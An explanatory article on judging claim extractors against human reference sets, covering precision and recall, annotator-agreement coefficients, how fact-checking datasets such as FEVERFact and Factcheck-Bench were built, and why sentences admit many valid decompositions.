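# Judging claim extractors against human claim sets: reference decompositions, annotator disagreement and the matching of claims

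## What claim extractors produce and how their output is compared with human claims

A claim extractor is a program that turns a text into a list of short declarative statements, or claims, that a person or another program can check separately for truth. Most extractors today are prompted language models. The text may be a news article, a politician's post, a debate transcript or a long chatbot answer, where a single paragraph can mix accurate statements with invented ones.

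The list of claims that an extractor returns for a text is called a decomposition of that text. A decomposition that people have written or approved is called a reference set, or gold decomposition. One way to judge an extractor is to measure how closely its list matches a reference set. But two careful people can divide the same text differently, so the score depends on whose list is used as the reference and on what counts as the same claim.

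### What an extractor does

An extractor selects the parts of a text that contain claims, divides them into separate statements and adds the context each one needs to stand alone. Some systems do all of this in one prompt. Claimify, a Microsoft Research extractor described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), works in stages, which makes the process easier to follow.

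Claimify splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to decide whether each one contains anything checkable. If only part of a sentence is checkable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part. The model then checks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence crediting AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both advances happened at both companies or that one happened at each. If the surrounding text does not show which meaning is intended, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. The model divides the remaining sentences into claims and adds missing context to make them decontextualised, meaning that a reader can understand them without the original text. In an answer about celebrities and the Middle East, "John has called for peace" can become the claim that John, a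 celebrity, has called for peace in the Middle East, with the added words in square brackets to mark them as inferred.

Whether the statement is true is decided after these stages, in a later step that retrieves evidence and reaches a verdict. If a newspaper misprints a date, a good extractor reproduces the misprint so that the checker can catch it. An extractor that dropped the date would make the article look more accurate than it is. Metropolitansky and Larson argue for evaluating extraction rigorously because omissions and distortions at this stage lead to misleading or incomplete conclusions, however good the checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also evaluates this stage carefully. Its three annotators judged the quality of model-made decompositions by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one.

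### Verifiable, check-worthy and entailed claims

A claim is verifiable if evidence could settle it, whether or not that evidence is available. According to the survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), detection tasks often ignore availability and look for any claim about the real world. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on detecting factual claims, counts any statement that explicitly presents verifiable facts, even if it also expresses an opinion. This includes "The shameful budget cut school funding by a tenth" but not "the budget was shameful".

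Check-worthiness is a judgement of importance. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) reports a 2015 definition under which a claim is check-worthy if the general public would be interested in knowing whether it is true, and notes that a claim's check-worthiness can change as events become less current. *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training check-worthiness detectors, treats check-worthiness as a continuum but uses two categories so that annotators can label consistently. A claim is more check-worthy if it is controversial or influences opinion or behaviour, and less so if it is trivial, purely subjective or of negligible consequence.

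Papers disagree on how check-worthiness relates to verifiability. The 2024 survey treats check-worthiness as a way of prioritising among verifiable claims, which makes it the narrower notion. *AFaCTA* describes the two as "perpendicular dimensions". The narrower reading is the practical one for fact-checkers, who can do nothing with an important statement that nobody can check. The distinction also affects scoring, because an extractor that returns every verifiable claim will appear to return too many when compared with a reference set that contains only the claims its annotators found important.

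One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A source should entail the claims extracted from it, but this is a weak requirement. Metropolitansky and Larson give the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". It entails the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes, which leaves out both numbers. The entailment doesn't hold in reverse, because a flag with numerous stars need not have fifty.

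### A running example

*Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) introduced FEVERFact, a dataset of about 4,400 Wikipedia sentences and the roughly 17,000 claims that annotators extracted from them. Each sentence comes with its neighbours for context. One sentence describes how Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years, then moved to Ireland and then to India, where she spent most of her life. The left column below shows the annotators' three claims for this sentence. The other two columns show invented outputs from two extractors, one coarse and one fine.

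| Human reference set | Coarse set (invented) | Fine set (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years. | 1. Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years and also lived in Ireland. | 1. Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia. |
| 2. Mother Teresa lived in Ireland. | 2. Mother Teresa lived most of her life in India. | 2. Mother Teresa's stay in Macedonia lasted eighteen years. |
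| 3. Mother Teresa lived most of her life in India. | | 3. Mother Teresa lived in Ireland. |
| | | 4. Mother Teresa moved from Ireland to India. |
| | | 5. Mother Teresa lived most of her life in India. |

The three sets differ mainly in granularity, or how finely they divide the text. The coarse set joins two stays that the annotators kept separate. The fine set splits the stay in Macedonia into a place and a duration. It also includes the move from Ireland to India, which the annotators left out although it is in the sentence. Even the human set involves some interpretation, since the sentence says only that she moved to Ireland and the annotators wrote that she lived there.

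An atomic claim holds a single piece of information. The claims in the fine set come closest to this, but that does not necessarily make it the best set. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation, partly because there is no clear point at which to stop dividing claims.

### Scoring with and without a reference set

Reference-free evaluation uses the source text and general criteria. Ullrich and colleagues check whether each claim describes a single entity, relation or process, is grammatical, makes sense alone, and is faithful to the source. None of these criteria can show that an extractor picked the right claims. Ullrich and colleagues argue that what makes a good set of claims varies by task, so written rules may do more harm than good, and they use human examples instead. Scoring against those examples is called reference-based evaluation.

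Its basic quantities come from information retrieval. Suppose some rule decides when an extracted claim and a reference claim match. Then:

- precision = extracted claims with a match in the reference set ÷ all extracted claims
- recall = reference claims with a match in the extracted set ÷ all reference claims
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an extractor returns eight claims and six of them match six of the ten in the reference set, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. This keeps an extractor from scoring well by returning one safe claim when the reference set has many. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns the factual accuracy of generated explanations, points out that a model stating one safe fact gets a precision of 1.0.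 Similarly, if an extractor returns one safe claim and the reference set has ten, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Papers count matched claims in different ways. *FactReview* (2026), on the automated checking of claims in peer review, divides a single count of matched claims by the number of extracted claims for precision and by the number of reference claims for recall. This works when every claim has at most one match. When the two sets differ in granularity, two extracted claims may match the same reference claim, so the number of matched extracted claims no longer equals the number of matched reference claims. *PaperTrail* (2026), on an interface for questions about scholarly papers, counts the two separately, as in the definitions above. Its extractor divided text more finely than the available reference sets did, so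 *PaperTrail* predicts that its measured precision will be too low, because some valid claims would have no match in the coarser reference.

Two papers can also report different figures for identical output because they average differently. *FactReview* adds up the counts over sixty complete lists of claims before computing its scores, so longer lists weigh more. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) computes its scores sentence by sentence. If one text has ten matches among twenty extracted claims and another has two among two, pooling the counts gives a precision of 12/22, or 0.55, whereas averaging the two texts' precisions gives 0.75.

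Ullrich and colleagues measure focus, the share of extracted claims that the reference set supports, and coverage, the share of reference claims that the extracted set supports. These are close to precision and recall, respectively. When people graded the outputs, GPT-4 Turbo, with three examples in its prompt, reached a coverage of 0.79 but a focus of only 0.24. A smaller Mistral model, which the team had trained on FEVERFact, reached a coverage of 0.69 and a focus of 0.60. The graders found 93 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims faithful to the source, so its low focus does not show that it wrote claims badly. The annotators had worked from the middle sentence of each three-sentence passage, but the models received the passage with that sentence unmarked. The Mistral model had many more examples from which to learn which sentence the annotators used, and reference-based scores are higher for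 models that extract claims from that sentence.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

A reference set or human grade deserves trust only if other annotators would have produced something similar. The simplest test is to have two people label the same list of claims, say as "good" or "bad", and count how often they agree. This raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. As AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* explains, two annotators who are unsure and choose arbitrarily between two labels will still agree fairly often.

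Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the luck. With p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement to expect by chance, they share the form

coefficient = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

which gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They differ over e. Let a and b be the shares of claims that the two annotators labelled "good", m the average of a and b, and n the number of claims. For two annotators, two labels and no missing answers:

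- Cohen's kappa: e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)
- Krippendorff's alpha: e = m² + (1 − m)², with p replaced by (1 − 1/(2n))p + 1/(2n), a small upward correction that fades as n grows
- Gwet's AC1: e = 2m(1 − m)

When both labels are common, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. In AgreeStat's made-up example, two raters sort 100 subjects into two categories. They agree on 35 subjects in one category and 40 in the other, and disagree on 25. Raw agreement is 0.75, and all three coefficients are between 0.50 and 0.51.

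Claim quality labels are rarely so balanced, because modern extractors seldom write bad claims. Suppose two annotators grade 100 claims. Both call 96 of them "good", and they disagree on the other four, with each annotator calling two of them "bad". Each has therefore called 98 percent of the claims "good".

| | Chance term e | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608 | −0.02 |
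| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392 | 0.96 |

Kappa and alpha compare the annotators with two people who label claims "good" 98 percent of the time without reading them. Such a pair would agree on about 96.08 percent of the claims, slightly more than the real annotators did. AC1 instead assumes that annotators guess at random on some hard items and are certain about the rest. Its formula treats an even split of labels as a sign of guessing, so a lopsided split implies almost no guessing and almost nothing is subtracted from the raw agreement.

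Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, use psychiatric diagnoses to argue for AC1. For three personality disorders, one pair of raters agreed on nine patients out of ten, yet kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The team, which included Gwet, concluded that AC1 was superior. But in each case one rater found the disorder in nobody and the other found it in a single patient. These ratings offer no evidence that the raters can recognise the disorder, so a kappa of 0 describes them fairly.

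Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to the formula itself. If two raters label independently and use "good" equally often, 2m(1 − m) is the probability that they *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. AC1 can therefore be high even when agreement is as low as the label counts permit. If two raters each use the same label 90 percent of the time, their agreement cannot fall below 80 percent, and at that minimum AC1 is still 0.76 while kappa is −0.11. Agreement is also at its minimum for the 100 claims above, where each annotator labelled two claims "bad" but never the same one. If they had shared one "bad" claim, with the same totals, kappa would have risen to 0.49 and AC1 only slightly, to 0.98.

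AC1 stays close to how often two annotators give the same label, whereas kappa and alpha are sensitive to whether the annotators give the rarer label to the same items. Vach and Gerke insist that the verbal scale many papers attach to kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect", should not be applied to AC1. Both kappa and AC1 are hard to interpret without the label counts.

When FEVERFact's annotators graded whether extracted claims stood on their own, the most common grade made up 91 percent of the total, alpha was −0.01 and AC1 was 0.85. Ullrich and colleagues considered alpha very inappropriate for such uneven grades and took the AC1 values as evidence of reliable annotation. The AC1 value reasonably supports the overall finding that nearly all the claims were decontextualised, but it is much weaker support for the grade of any particular claim, because an alpha near zero gives no evidence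 that the annotators spotted the same failures. The two measures were much closer for focus (alpha 0.75, AC1 0.80) and coverage (alpha 0.64, AC1 0.66).

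## How human reference claims are collected

Most of the people whose claims now serve as references did not write them to judge claim extractors. Some were writing test material for fact-checking systems, some were correcting a language model's draft to check a chatbot's answers, and some were Wikipedia editors splitting long sentences. Their instructions and purposes affect which claims a reference set contains, and so which extractors score well against it.

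### Writing claims from scratch

The claims in FEVERFact, the source of the Mother Teresa example, come from an older dataset called FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built to test systems that check claims against Wikipedia. Each annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular article and wrote claims about the article's subject, each containing a single piece of information. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the annotators were told to write two to five claims per sentence and saw the neighbouring sentences and the page title for context.

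Annotators also saw a "dictionary", which gave the opening sentence of each article linked from the source sentence. Claims based on the source sentence alone would mostly have been paraphrases, too easy to verify, while claims based on general knowledge might have been impossible to verify in Wikipedia. The dictionary let annotators use a limited set of outside facts. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) explains that they had to disregard anything else they knew about the world.

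Some FEVER claims combine facts from more than one article, which suits a test of fact-checking better than a test of extraction. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The article on the riots names Los Angeles County, but the evidence that it is the most populous comes from the article on the county. A fact-checking system should be able to combine the two, but an extractor that sees only the first article cannot produce the claim.

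FEVERFact uses some of FEVER's true claims. The data that Ullrich and colleagues started from identified each claim's source sentence only by a number, and the file that matched numbers to sentences had been in an Amazon storage folder that no longer existed. They reconstructed the matches in four steps:

1. They grouped the claims that shared a source number.
2. For each group, they found the Wikipedia article that appeared most often in FEVER's evidence for those claims.
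3. They ran an entailment model over the article, sentence by sentence, and chose the sentence that entailed the most claims in the group.
4. They dropped any group in which no sentence entailed any claim.

To check the result, they examined 89 of the recovered sentences and their 350 claims. For 84 of the 89 (94.4 percent), the whole group of claims could have come from the recovered sentence, with the title and neighbouring sentences needed only to work out what words such as "she" referred to. The method assumes that annotators used nothing beyond the source sentence, although FEVER's dictionary makes this doubtful. But a single claim with an outside fact would make a group fail the check, and only five groups failed, so such claims seem to be rare in FEVERFact. If the same rate holds throughout, about 250 of its 4,400 sentences have at least one reference claim that could not have come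 from them. An extractor can lose coverage on these sentences even if it extracts every claim they contain.

### What the quota leaves out

A set of claims can be faithful to its source sentence and still omit much of it. FEVERFact has a median of four claims per sentence. To estimate how much these leave out, Ullrich and colleagues used a program to find names, such as those of people and places, in the sentences and the claims. About 67 percent of the name words in the sentences also appeared in the claims. They describe this measure as rough and want further annotation, but conclude that the claims cover most of the information and are suitable as a reference.

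The 67 percent name recall does not measure what share of the possible claims the annotators wrote. Their claims for the Mother Teresa sentence mention all three countries in it, Macedonia, Ireland and India, so its name recall is perfect even though the move from Ireland to India is missing. Name recall can also understate how complete the claims are, because an annotator who shortens a name drops words but no information. Rewording is unlikely to explain a missing third, however, so many sentences probably contain facts about named people or places that no reference claim states.

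The next sentence in the Mother Teresa passage shows how the instructions could produce such gaps. It says that in 1950 she founded the Missionaries of Charity, a Roman Catholic religious congregation that in 2012 had over 4,500 sisters and was active in 133 countries. A fine decomposition might contain six claims:

1. Mother Teresa founded the Missionaries of Charity.
2. Mother Teresa founded the Missionaries of Charity in 1950.
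3. The Missionaries of Charity is Roman Catholic.
4. The Missionaries of Charity is a religious congregation.
5. The Missionaries of Charity had over 4,500 sisters in 2012.
6. The Missionaries of Charity was active in 133 countries in 2012.

The quota of five excludes at least one of these six claims. The instruction to write about the article's subject could exclude the last four, which are about the congregation. If an extractor returns all six, its precision is 0.83 against a reference with five of them and 0.33 against a reference with only the first two. Its recall is 1.0 in both cases. Gaps in the reference therefore lower a thorough extractor's focus score but not its coverage score. The quota also sets a minimum of two claims, so when a sentence contains only one fact, the annotator has to find a second claim, perhaps by splitting the fact more finely than usual.

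It is hard to tell why a claim is missing from FEVERFact. The annotator may have thought it unimportant, or may have already written enough claims. Ullrich and colleagues call FEVERFact's claims check-worthy, but they acknowledge that FEVER's instructions are not based on any specific notion of check-worthiness and amount to "a sort of a dummy objective". They add that a complete set would be extremely hard to annotate, because even a simple compound sentence can contain a large number of relations. So a claim's presence in FEVERFact is decent evidence that an extractor should return it, but its absence is only weak evidence that the extractor should leave it out.

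FEVER's quality checks could not have caught these omissions. The annotators who later labelled the claims as supported or refuted excluded 6.63 percent as too vague or ambiguous, but they did not know which sentence each claim had come from. A related check suggests that omissions were common in this kind of work. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of claims. Measured against the experts' selections, the regular annotators had 95 percent precision but only 72 percent recall. Thorne and colleagues recommend that when an automatic system selects evidence the annotators missed, people should judge afterwards whether the apparent errors are real. The same approach would work for extracted claims that have no match in the reference.

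### Correcting a model's draft

Annotators can also start from a list of claims written by a language model. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this to measure what share of the statements in chatbot-written biographies are supported by Wikipedia. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, divided the biographies into "atomic facts", and annotators could accept or revise its divisions. A second group of annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

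An atomic fact here means the same as an atomic claim, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of FActScore, keeps its definition. That definition does not make clear whether "lived in Macedonia for eighteen years" is one piece of information or two. Annotators with no firm view could leave InstructGPT's split unchanged.

The second dataset of this kind, *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), has longer guidelines. It uses 94 ChatGPT answers selected for being dense with facts and likely to contain errors. ChatGPT drafted the claims one sentence at a time, because it tended to lose or invent information when it divided a whole answer at once. Ten annotators, from Master's students to professors, corrected the drafts in pairs. The two annotators in each pair worked alone first, then discussed their differences to reach agreement. They brought in a third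 person for the hardest cases and discarded any that remained unresolved.

Wang and colleagues call the notion of an atomic claim "subjective and ambiguous", so their guidelines set practical limits on splitting. Annotators should split a sentence that contains too much information, but not too finely. For example, the claim that the Capitol Hill riots happened on January 6, 2021 should not become separate claims about the year and the day. Facts should also stay together if they depend strongly on each other and a single passage of evidence would probably cover them. Under this rule, Mother Teresa's eighteen years in Macedonia would probably remain one claim, as in FEVERFact.

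The two datasets differ in granularity. The biographies in *FActScore* have just over four facts per sentence, whereas *Factcheck-Bench* has about 2.4 claims for each sentence that contains anything worth checking. The guidelines may not fully explain this difference, because the texts differ too.

In *Factcheck-Bench*, the annotators kept ChatGPT's number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences and barely changed the wording of those claims, with an average word overlap of 0.88. Wang and colleagues interpret this as high agreement between the human and automatic decompositions. But the annotators were editing ChatGPT's claims, so these figures measure how little they changed them. They might have divided the same sentences quite differently without a draft.

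In 48 of the remaining 66 sentences, the annotators ended up with fewer claims than ChatGPT, and in the other 18 they ended up with more. Perhaps ChatGPT left little out, or perhaps annotators notice a bad claim on the screen more easily than a missing one. To tell these explanations apart, other annotators would have to write claims for some of the same sentences without a draft.

A corrected draft favors extractors that divide and phrase claims as the drafting model did. It can also penalize a better extractor, because a valid claim that was absent from the draft and that the correctors didn't add will look like an error. This is a particular concern for these two datasets because their drafts came from InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now several generations old.

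In some newer projects, a model alone divides the text into claims. For *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini divide sentences from 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into almost 150,000 claims. In a pilot, people judged whether the cited sources supported 160 of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini made these judgements for the full dataset. Walden and colleagues consider the claims highly faithful to the articles but warn that some may misrepresent what the articles say. The dataset serves its purpose of measuring how well Wikipedia's sources support its text, but if it were used as a reference for extraction, extractors would score well mainly by producing claims similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

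### Reusing sentences that someone has already split

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) presents an extractor that checks and repairs its own claims, along with three benchmarks to test it. People wrote the reference sentences for only one of these, WikiSplitBench, which contains examples of Wikipedia editors rewriting a long sentence as two simpler ones. Tran and colleagues took the examples from an existing collection, keeping only those with an entailment probability of at least 0.90 and at least five tokens (roughly, words) in each new sentence. The main version has 1,000 examples.

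The editors were writing to improve an article, so their sentences are often poor claims. In 46.2 percent of the examples, the second sentence begins with a pronoun, as in "She has been a member of the Riksdag since 1998". An extractor that correctly replaces "She" with "Karin Enström" produces a better claim than the reference, but a scoring method that compares words may count it as a failure.

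The editors also always split the original sentence into two reference sentences, however much it contained. One reference sentence says that a man served as both Foreign Minister and Minister of Interior of the Independent State of Croatia. An extractor in the *CREDENCE* experiments divided this into two claims, one for each post. Both claims are reasonable, but the reference has only one sentence for them to match.

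A program wrote the reference claims in ClaimDecompBench. It uses a set of rules to split 1,000 compound sentences into clauses. The sentences were written by journalists and come from AG News, a collection of news headlines and descriptions. Tran and colleagues kept an example if its clauses preserved at least 80 percent of the numbers and dates in the original, so a reference can omit some of them. They say that the benchmark is suitable only for relative comparisons, one of which favours their own prompt over the one from *FActScore*. Their prompt tells the model to split sentences at conjunctions, which would give it an advantage if the rules split the news sentences in the same places.

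They describe the references in their third benchmark, SocialClaimSplit, as human-written, but explain that they built the dataset by splitting text at words such as "and", "but" and "because", using the same logic as their extractor's repair step. They acknowledge that this is circular and base their broader conclusions on the other two benchmarks.

### Cost, completeness and independence

| Reference set | Who produced the claims | Claims per sentence | Likely gaps |
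|---|---|---|---|
| FEVERFact | Annotators, from scratch | Median of 4, quota of 2 to 5 | Facts beyond the quota or about other subjects |
| FActScore | InstructGPT, with human revision | Just over 4 | Facts missing from the draft |
| Factcheck-Bench | ChatGPT, with revision by pairs of annotators | About 2.4 | Facts missing from the draft |
| WikiSplitBench | Wikipedia editors | Always 2 | Finer divisions, and names in place of pronouns |
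| ClaimDecompBench | Splitting rules | Depends on the rules | Some numbers and dates |

Reusing existing material takes the least work, since it needs only a script to select and filter examples. The time and money spent on correcting drafts are harder to isolate. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per fact, but this included checking the facts against Wikipedia. In *Factcheck-Bench*, annotators took about an hour and a half to annotate a 120-word answer by hand, but 15 to 30 minutes per answer of 50 to 150 words with a tool that supplied draft claims. The tool also retrieved evidence, which had been the slowest part of the work, so the drafts account for only some of the time saved.

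Of the five sets, *Factcheck-Bench* probably comes closest to completeness at its chosen granularity. Its annotators had no quota, and Wang and colleagues assumed that a chatbot's users want to know whether every factual claim in an answer is true. FEVERFact and WikiSplitBench depend less on current extractors because no language model drafted their claims, although entailment models helped select the examples in both. Ideally, annotators would write every claim they could find without starting from a draft, but this would also be the slowest option.

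A model can rank first against one reference set and last against another. Tran and colleagues tested four models with the same prompt and scored them with an F1 based on similarity of meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on SocialClaimSplit (0.99) and last on WikiSplitBench (0.87) and ClaimDecompBench (0.81). The datasets differ in their source texts as well as their references, so the cause is uncertain. Granularity is a plausible cause, since the references in the 100-example version of SocialClaimSplit average 10.8 claims per text and those in WikiSplitBench always have two.

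## Why one sentence has many correct decompositions

A decomposition is faithful if the source text entails every claim in it, and complete if its claims together cover everything checkable in the text. Many different lists of claims can meet both standards for the same sentence, because the common definitions of a claim leave some choices to whoever writes the list. An extractor that chooses differently from the annotators can score lower against their reference set without having made a mistake.

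### Choices that change the list

The most basic choice is how far to split a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". Most people would probably write one claim for each state. But the sentence also entails that at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban, that California has implemented a ban, and that California exists. Requiring claims to be faithful to the sentence would not exclude the last one, although few people would want it in a reference set.

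Even a simple conjunction can be split in more than one way. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". The obvious answer is two, but an annotator who separates being tall from being very tall gets three. Several conjunctions in one sentence multiply the count. In one of the worked examples in Claimify's prompt, two people discuss how mentorship and networking can lead to promotions and raises, and the model answer lists twelve claims. Other conjunctions can't be split without losing meaning. "Anna and Ben are married" normally means that they are married to each other, but this is lost if the sentence is split into "Anna is married" and "Ben is married".

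Conditionals allow some divisions and rule out others. "If you move to a new town, you must register your address and your car" can stay as one claim or become two that each repeat the condition, and the two versions are logically equivalent. The condition can't be dropped, because the sentence does not entail that you must register your car. Claimify's prompt includes an example about a bill that recommends funding new school equipment when schools submit evidence that their current equipment is outdated, and the prompt's model answer keeps the recommendation and the condition together.

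Annotators also differ over how much context to repeat. One might write that Mother Teresa lived in Ireland, and another that Mother Teresa, the founder of the Missionaries of Charity, lived in Ireland. The second version helps readers who may not know who she was, but it adds a second fact.

Decompositions also differ in how much implied content they include. A sentence in Metropolitansky and Larson's data credits a Google policy with some of the company's most popular products, such as Gmail. One extractor returned the claim that the policy led to Gmail but left out the implied claim that Gmail is popular, which Metropolitansky and Larson count as an omission. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. From a sentence that gives the astronaut Michael Collins's date of birth and the year of his Apollo 11 mission, they extract the claim that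 he was born before he took part in the mission. This follows from the sentence, but many annotators would not say the writer claimed it.

A reported statement can yield one claim or two, depending on its wording. If John says that a bridge is unsafe, the sentence entails that he said so but not that the bridge is unsafe, so Metropolitansky and Larson instruct Claimify to keep the attribution. They also reject the claim that light always travels at a constant speed when the source refers to Einstein's *recognition* that it does, because the claim turns one person's view into a general assertion. But people can only recognise what is true, so a writer who chooses that word endorses the view as well. An annotator could therefore reasonably extract both the recognition and the fact about light.

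Unlike the examples above, some sentences have two meanings, and faithful annotators can then extract claims about different facts. "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi" could mean that Taniguchi announced the project or that he created it. Another sentence begins "According to CNN" and contains praise for solar power, followed by a prediction that solar could dominate the US electricity grid. The prediction could be CNN's or the writer's. Claimify discarded both sentences, but an annotator with a quota of claims to write would have to pick a reading, and an extractor that picked the other one would appear wrong.

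### Claims that stand alone and claims that are short

Of these choices, the amount of context is the hardest to settle, because a good claim should be both self-contained and short. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss the claim that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. They argue that replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a checker might find evidence about someone else with that name. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves the problem. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more surely, but a report on the championships might mention neither, and so would no longer support the whole claim.

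Gunjal and Durrett turn this into a two-part rule. A claim read alone must keep the meaning it had in context, and among the wordings that do this, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. The rule explains why "footballer" is a better addition than a date of birth. It is less helpful to someone writing a reference set, who would have to know which documents exist and whose answer could change with the collection.

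Gunjal and Durrett also tested how much harm extra context can do. They had a model add context to claims from *Factcheck-Bench*. For example, the claim that an album came out in 2018 became the claim that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out in 2018. They then generated evidence that supported the original claim but left out the added detail. With a simple prompt for adding context, 13.4 percent of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9 percent with a more restrictive prompt. They checked these cases by hand and judged that 72.5 percent of those from the simple prompt and 43.8 percent of those from the restrictive one did contain too much context, or about 10 percent and 2 percent of all claims. They designed the evidence to expose this problem, so real documents might cause it less often.

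Annotators cannot easily tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. But if Smith was speaking about electric vehicles, a checker who finds him opposing healthcare regulation will reach the wrong verdict. A claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, although only one court fits the description. Metropolitansky and Larson propose adding as much context as possible and seeing whether the verdict changes. That is a sensible test for a fact-checking system, but annotators who write reference claims normally have to decide before anyone has looked for evidence.

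Context also makes claims overlap. In the fine set for the Mother Teresa sentence, the first claim is that she lived in Macedonia, and the second is that her stay in Macedonia lasted eighteen years. The second claim needs the words "in Macedonia" to make sense alone, but those words make it entail the first. Shortening it to "The stay lasted eighteen years" would remove the overlap but leave a claim that nobody could check. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as a tension between independence and simplicity, because independent facts tend to be wordy, while simple ones tend to depend on others in ways that are easy to miss.

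### When two lists carry the same content

Entailment can be used to compare two decompositions even when their individual claims do not match one to one. The decompositions have the same content if all the claims in each, taken together, entail every claim in the other.

The coarse set for the Mother Teresa sentence, on the left below, passes this test against another invented set.

| Coarse set | Another two-claim set |
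|---|---|
| 1. Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years and also lived in Ireland. | 1. Mother Teresa lived in Macedonia for eighteen years. |
| 2. Mother Teresa lived most of her life in India. | 2. Mother Teresa lived in Ireland and lived most of her life in India. |

No claim on the left is equivalent to any claim on the right, so a scoring rule that accepts only equivalent claims would give a precision and recall of zero, even though anyone who accepts one list must accept the other. Neither list is finer, since they have the same number of claims and each joins two facts that the other separates. The fine set and the human reference set do differ in content, because the fine set entails everything in the reference, but the reference does not entail that she moved from Ireland to India.

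Lists with the same content can also differ in length. Suppose an annotator writes one claim for each state in the plastic bag sentence, and an extractor returns those two claims plus the three weaker ones, ending with "California exists". The extra claims add no content because the first two already entail them. But if only the first two count as matches, the extractor's precision is 0.4.

Splitting a sentence can easily lose content, even when every resulting claim is faithful. Metropolitansky and Larson show this with the statement that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. One extractor returned two claims, that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. Both are faithful, but together they do not entail that music can stimulate the release of dopamine. The language model that Metropolitansky and Larson used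 to judge coverage did not detect the omission.

### Proposals for a canonical unit

If everyone divided text into the same smallest units, most of these differences would disappear. Annotators would know when to stop splitting, and a mismatch between an extractor and a reference set would indicate a real error. Wanner and colleagues look for such a unit in philosophy and linguistics.

They start from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals, and atomic facts make up all other facts. They combine it with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats events as individuals too. A verb such as "die" introduces an event, and each of the person, time and place has a separate relation to that event.

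Their worked example is a sentence about the film director Alfred Hitchcock. It gives the date and place of his death (April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California) and adds that he left a rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films, which still captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. In neo-Davidsonian form, the part about his death looks roughly like this:

∃e [Dying(e) ∧ Patient(e, Hitchcock) ∧ Month(e, April) ∧ Day(e, 29) ∧ Year(e, 1980) ∧ Place(e, Bel-Air)] ∧ In(Bel-Air, California)

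In words, there was an event e that was a death, the one who died was Hitchcock, the month was April, and so on. The first two conditions together give the claim that Hitchcock passed away. Each of the others gives one more claim, for a total of six. The rest of the sentence gives nine more.

| Part of the sentence | Wanner and colleagues, by hand | Model with their examples | Model with FActScore's examples |
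|---|---|---|---|
| Death and its date | 4: he died; in April; on the 29th; in 1980 | 1 | 1 |
| Place of death | 2: in Bel-Air; Bel-Air is in California | 1 | 1 |
| Legacy | 3: he left one; it is rich; it contains films | 2 | 1 |
| Qualities of the films | 2: suspenseful; thrilling | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of the films | 4: two effects on each of two groups | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 6 |

The middle column comes from a language model whose prompt included examples that Wanner and colleagues decomposed by hand. The model separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling", which no other method in their comparison did. But it did not split the date, and it omitted that the legacy was rich. It also paired "captivate" with audiences and "inspire" with filmmakers, producing two claims where the sentence supports four.

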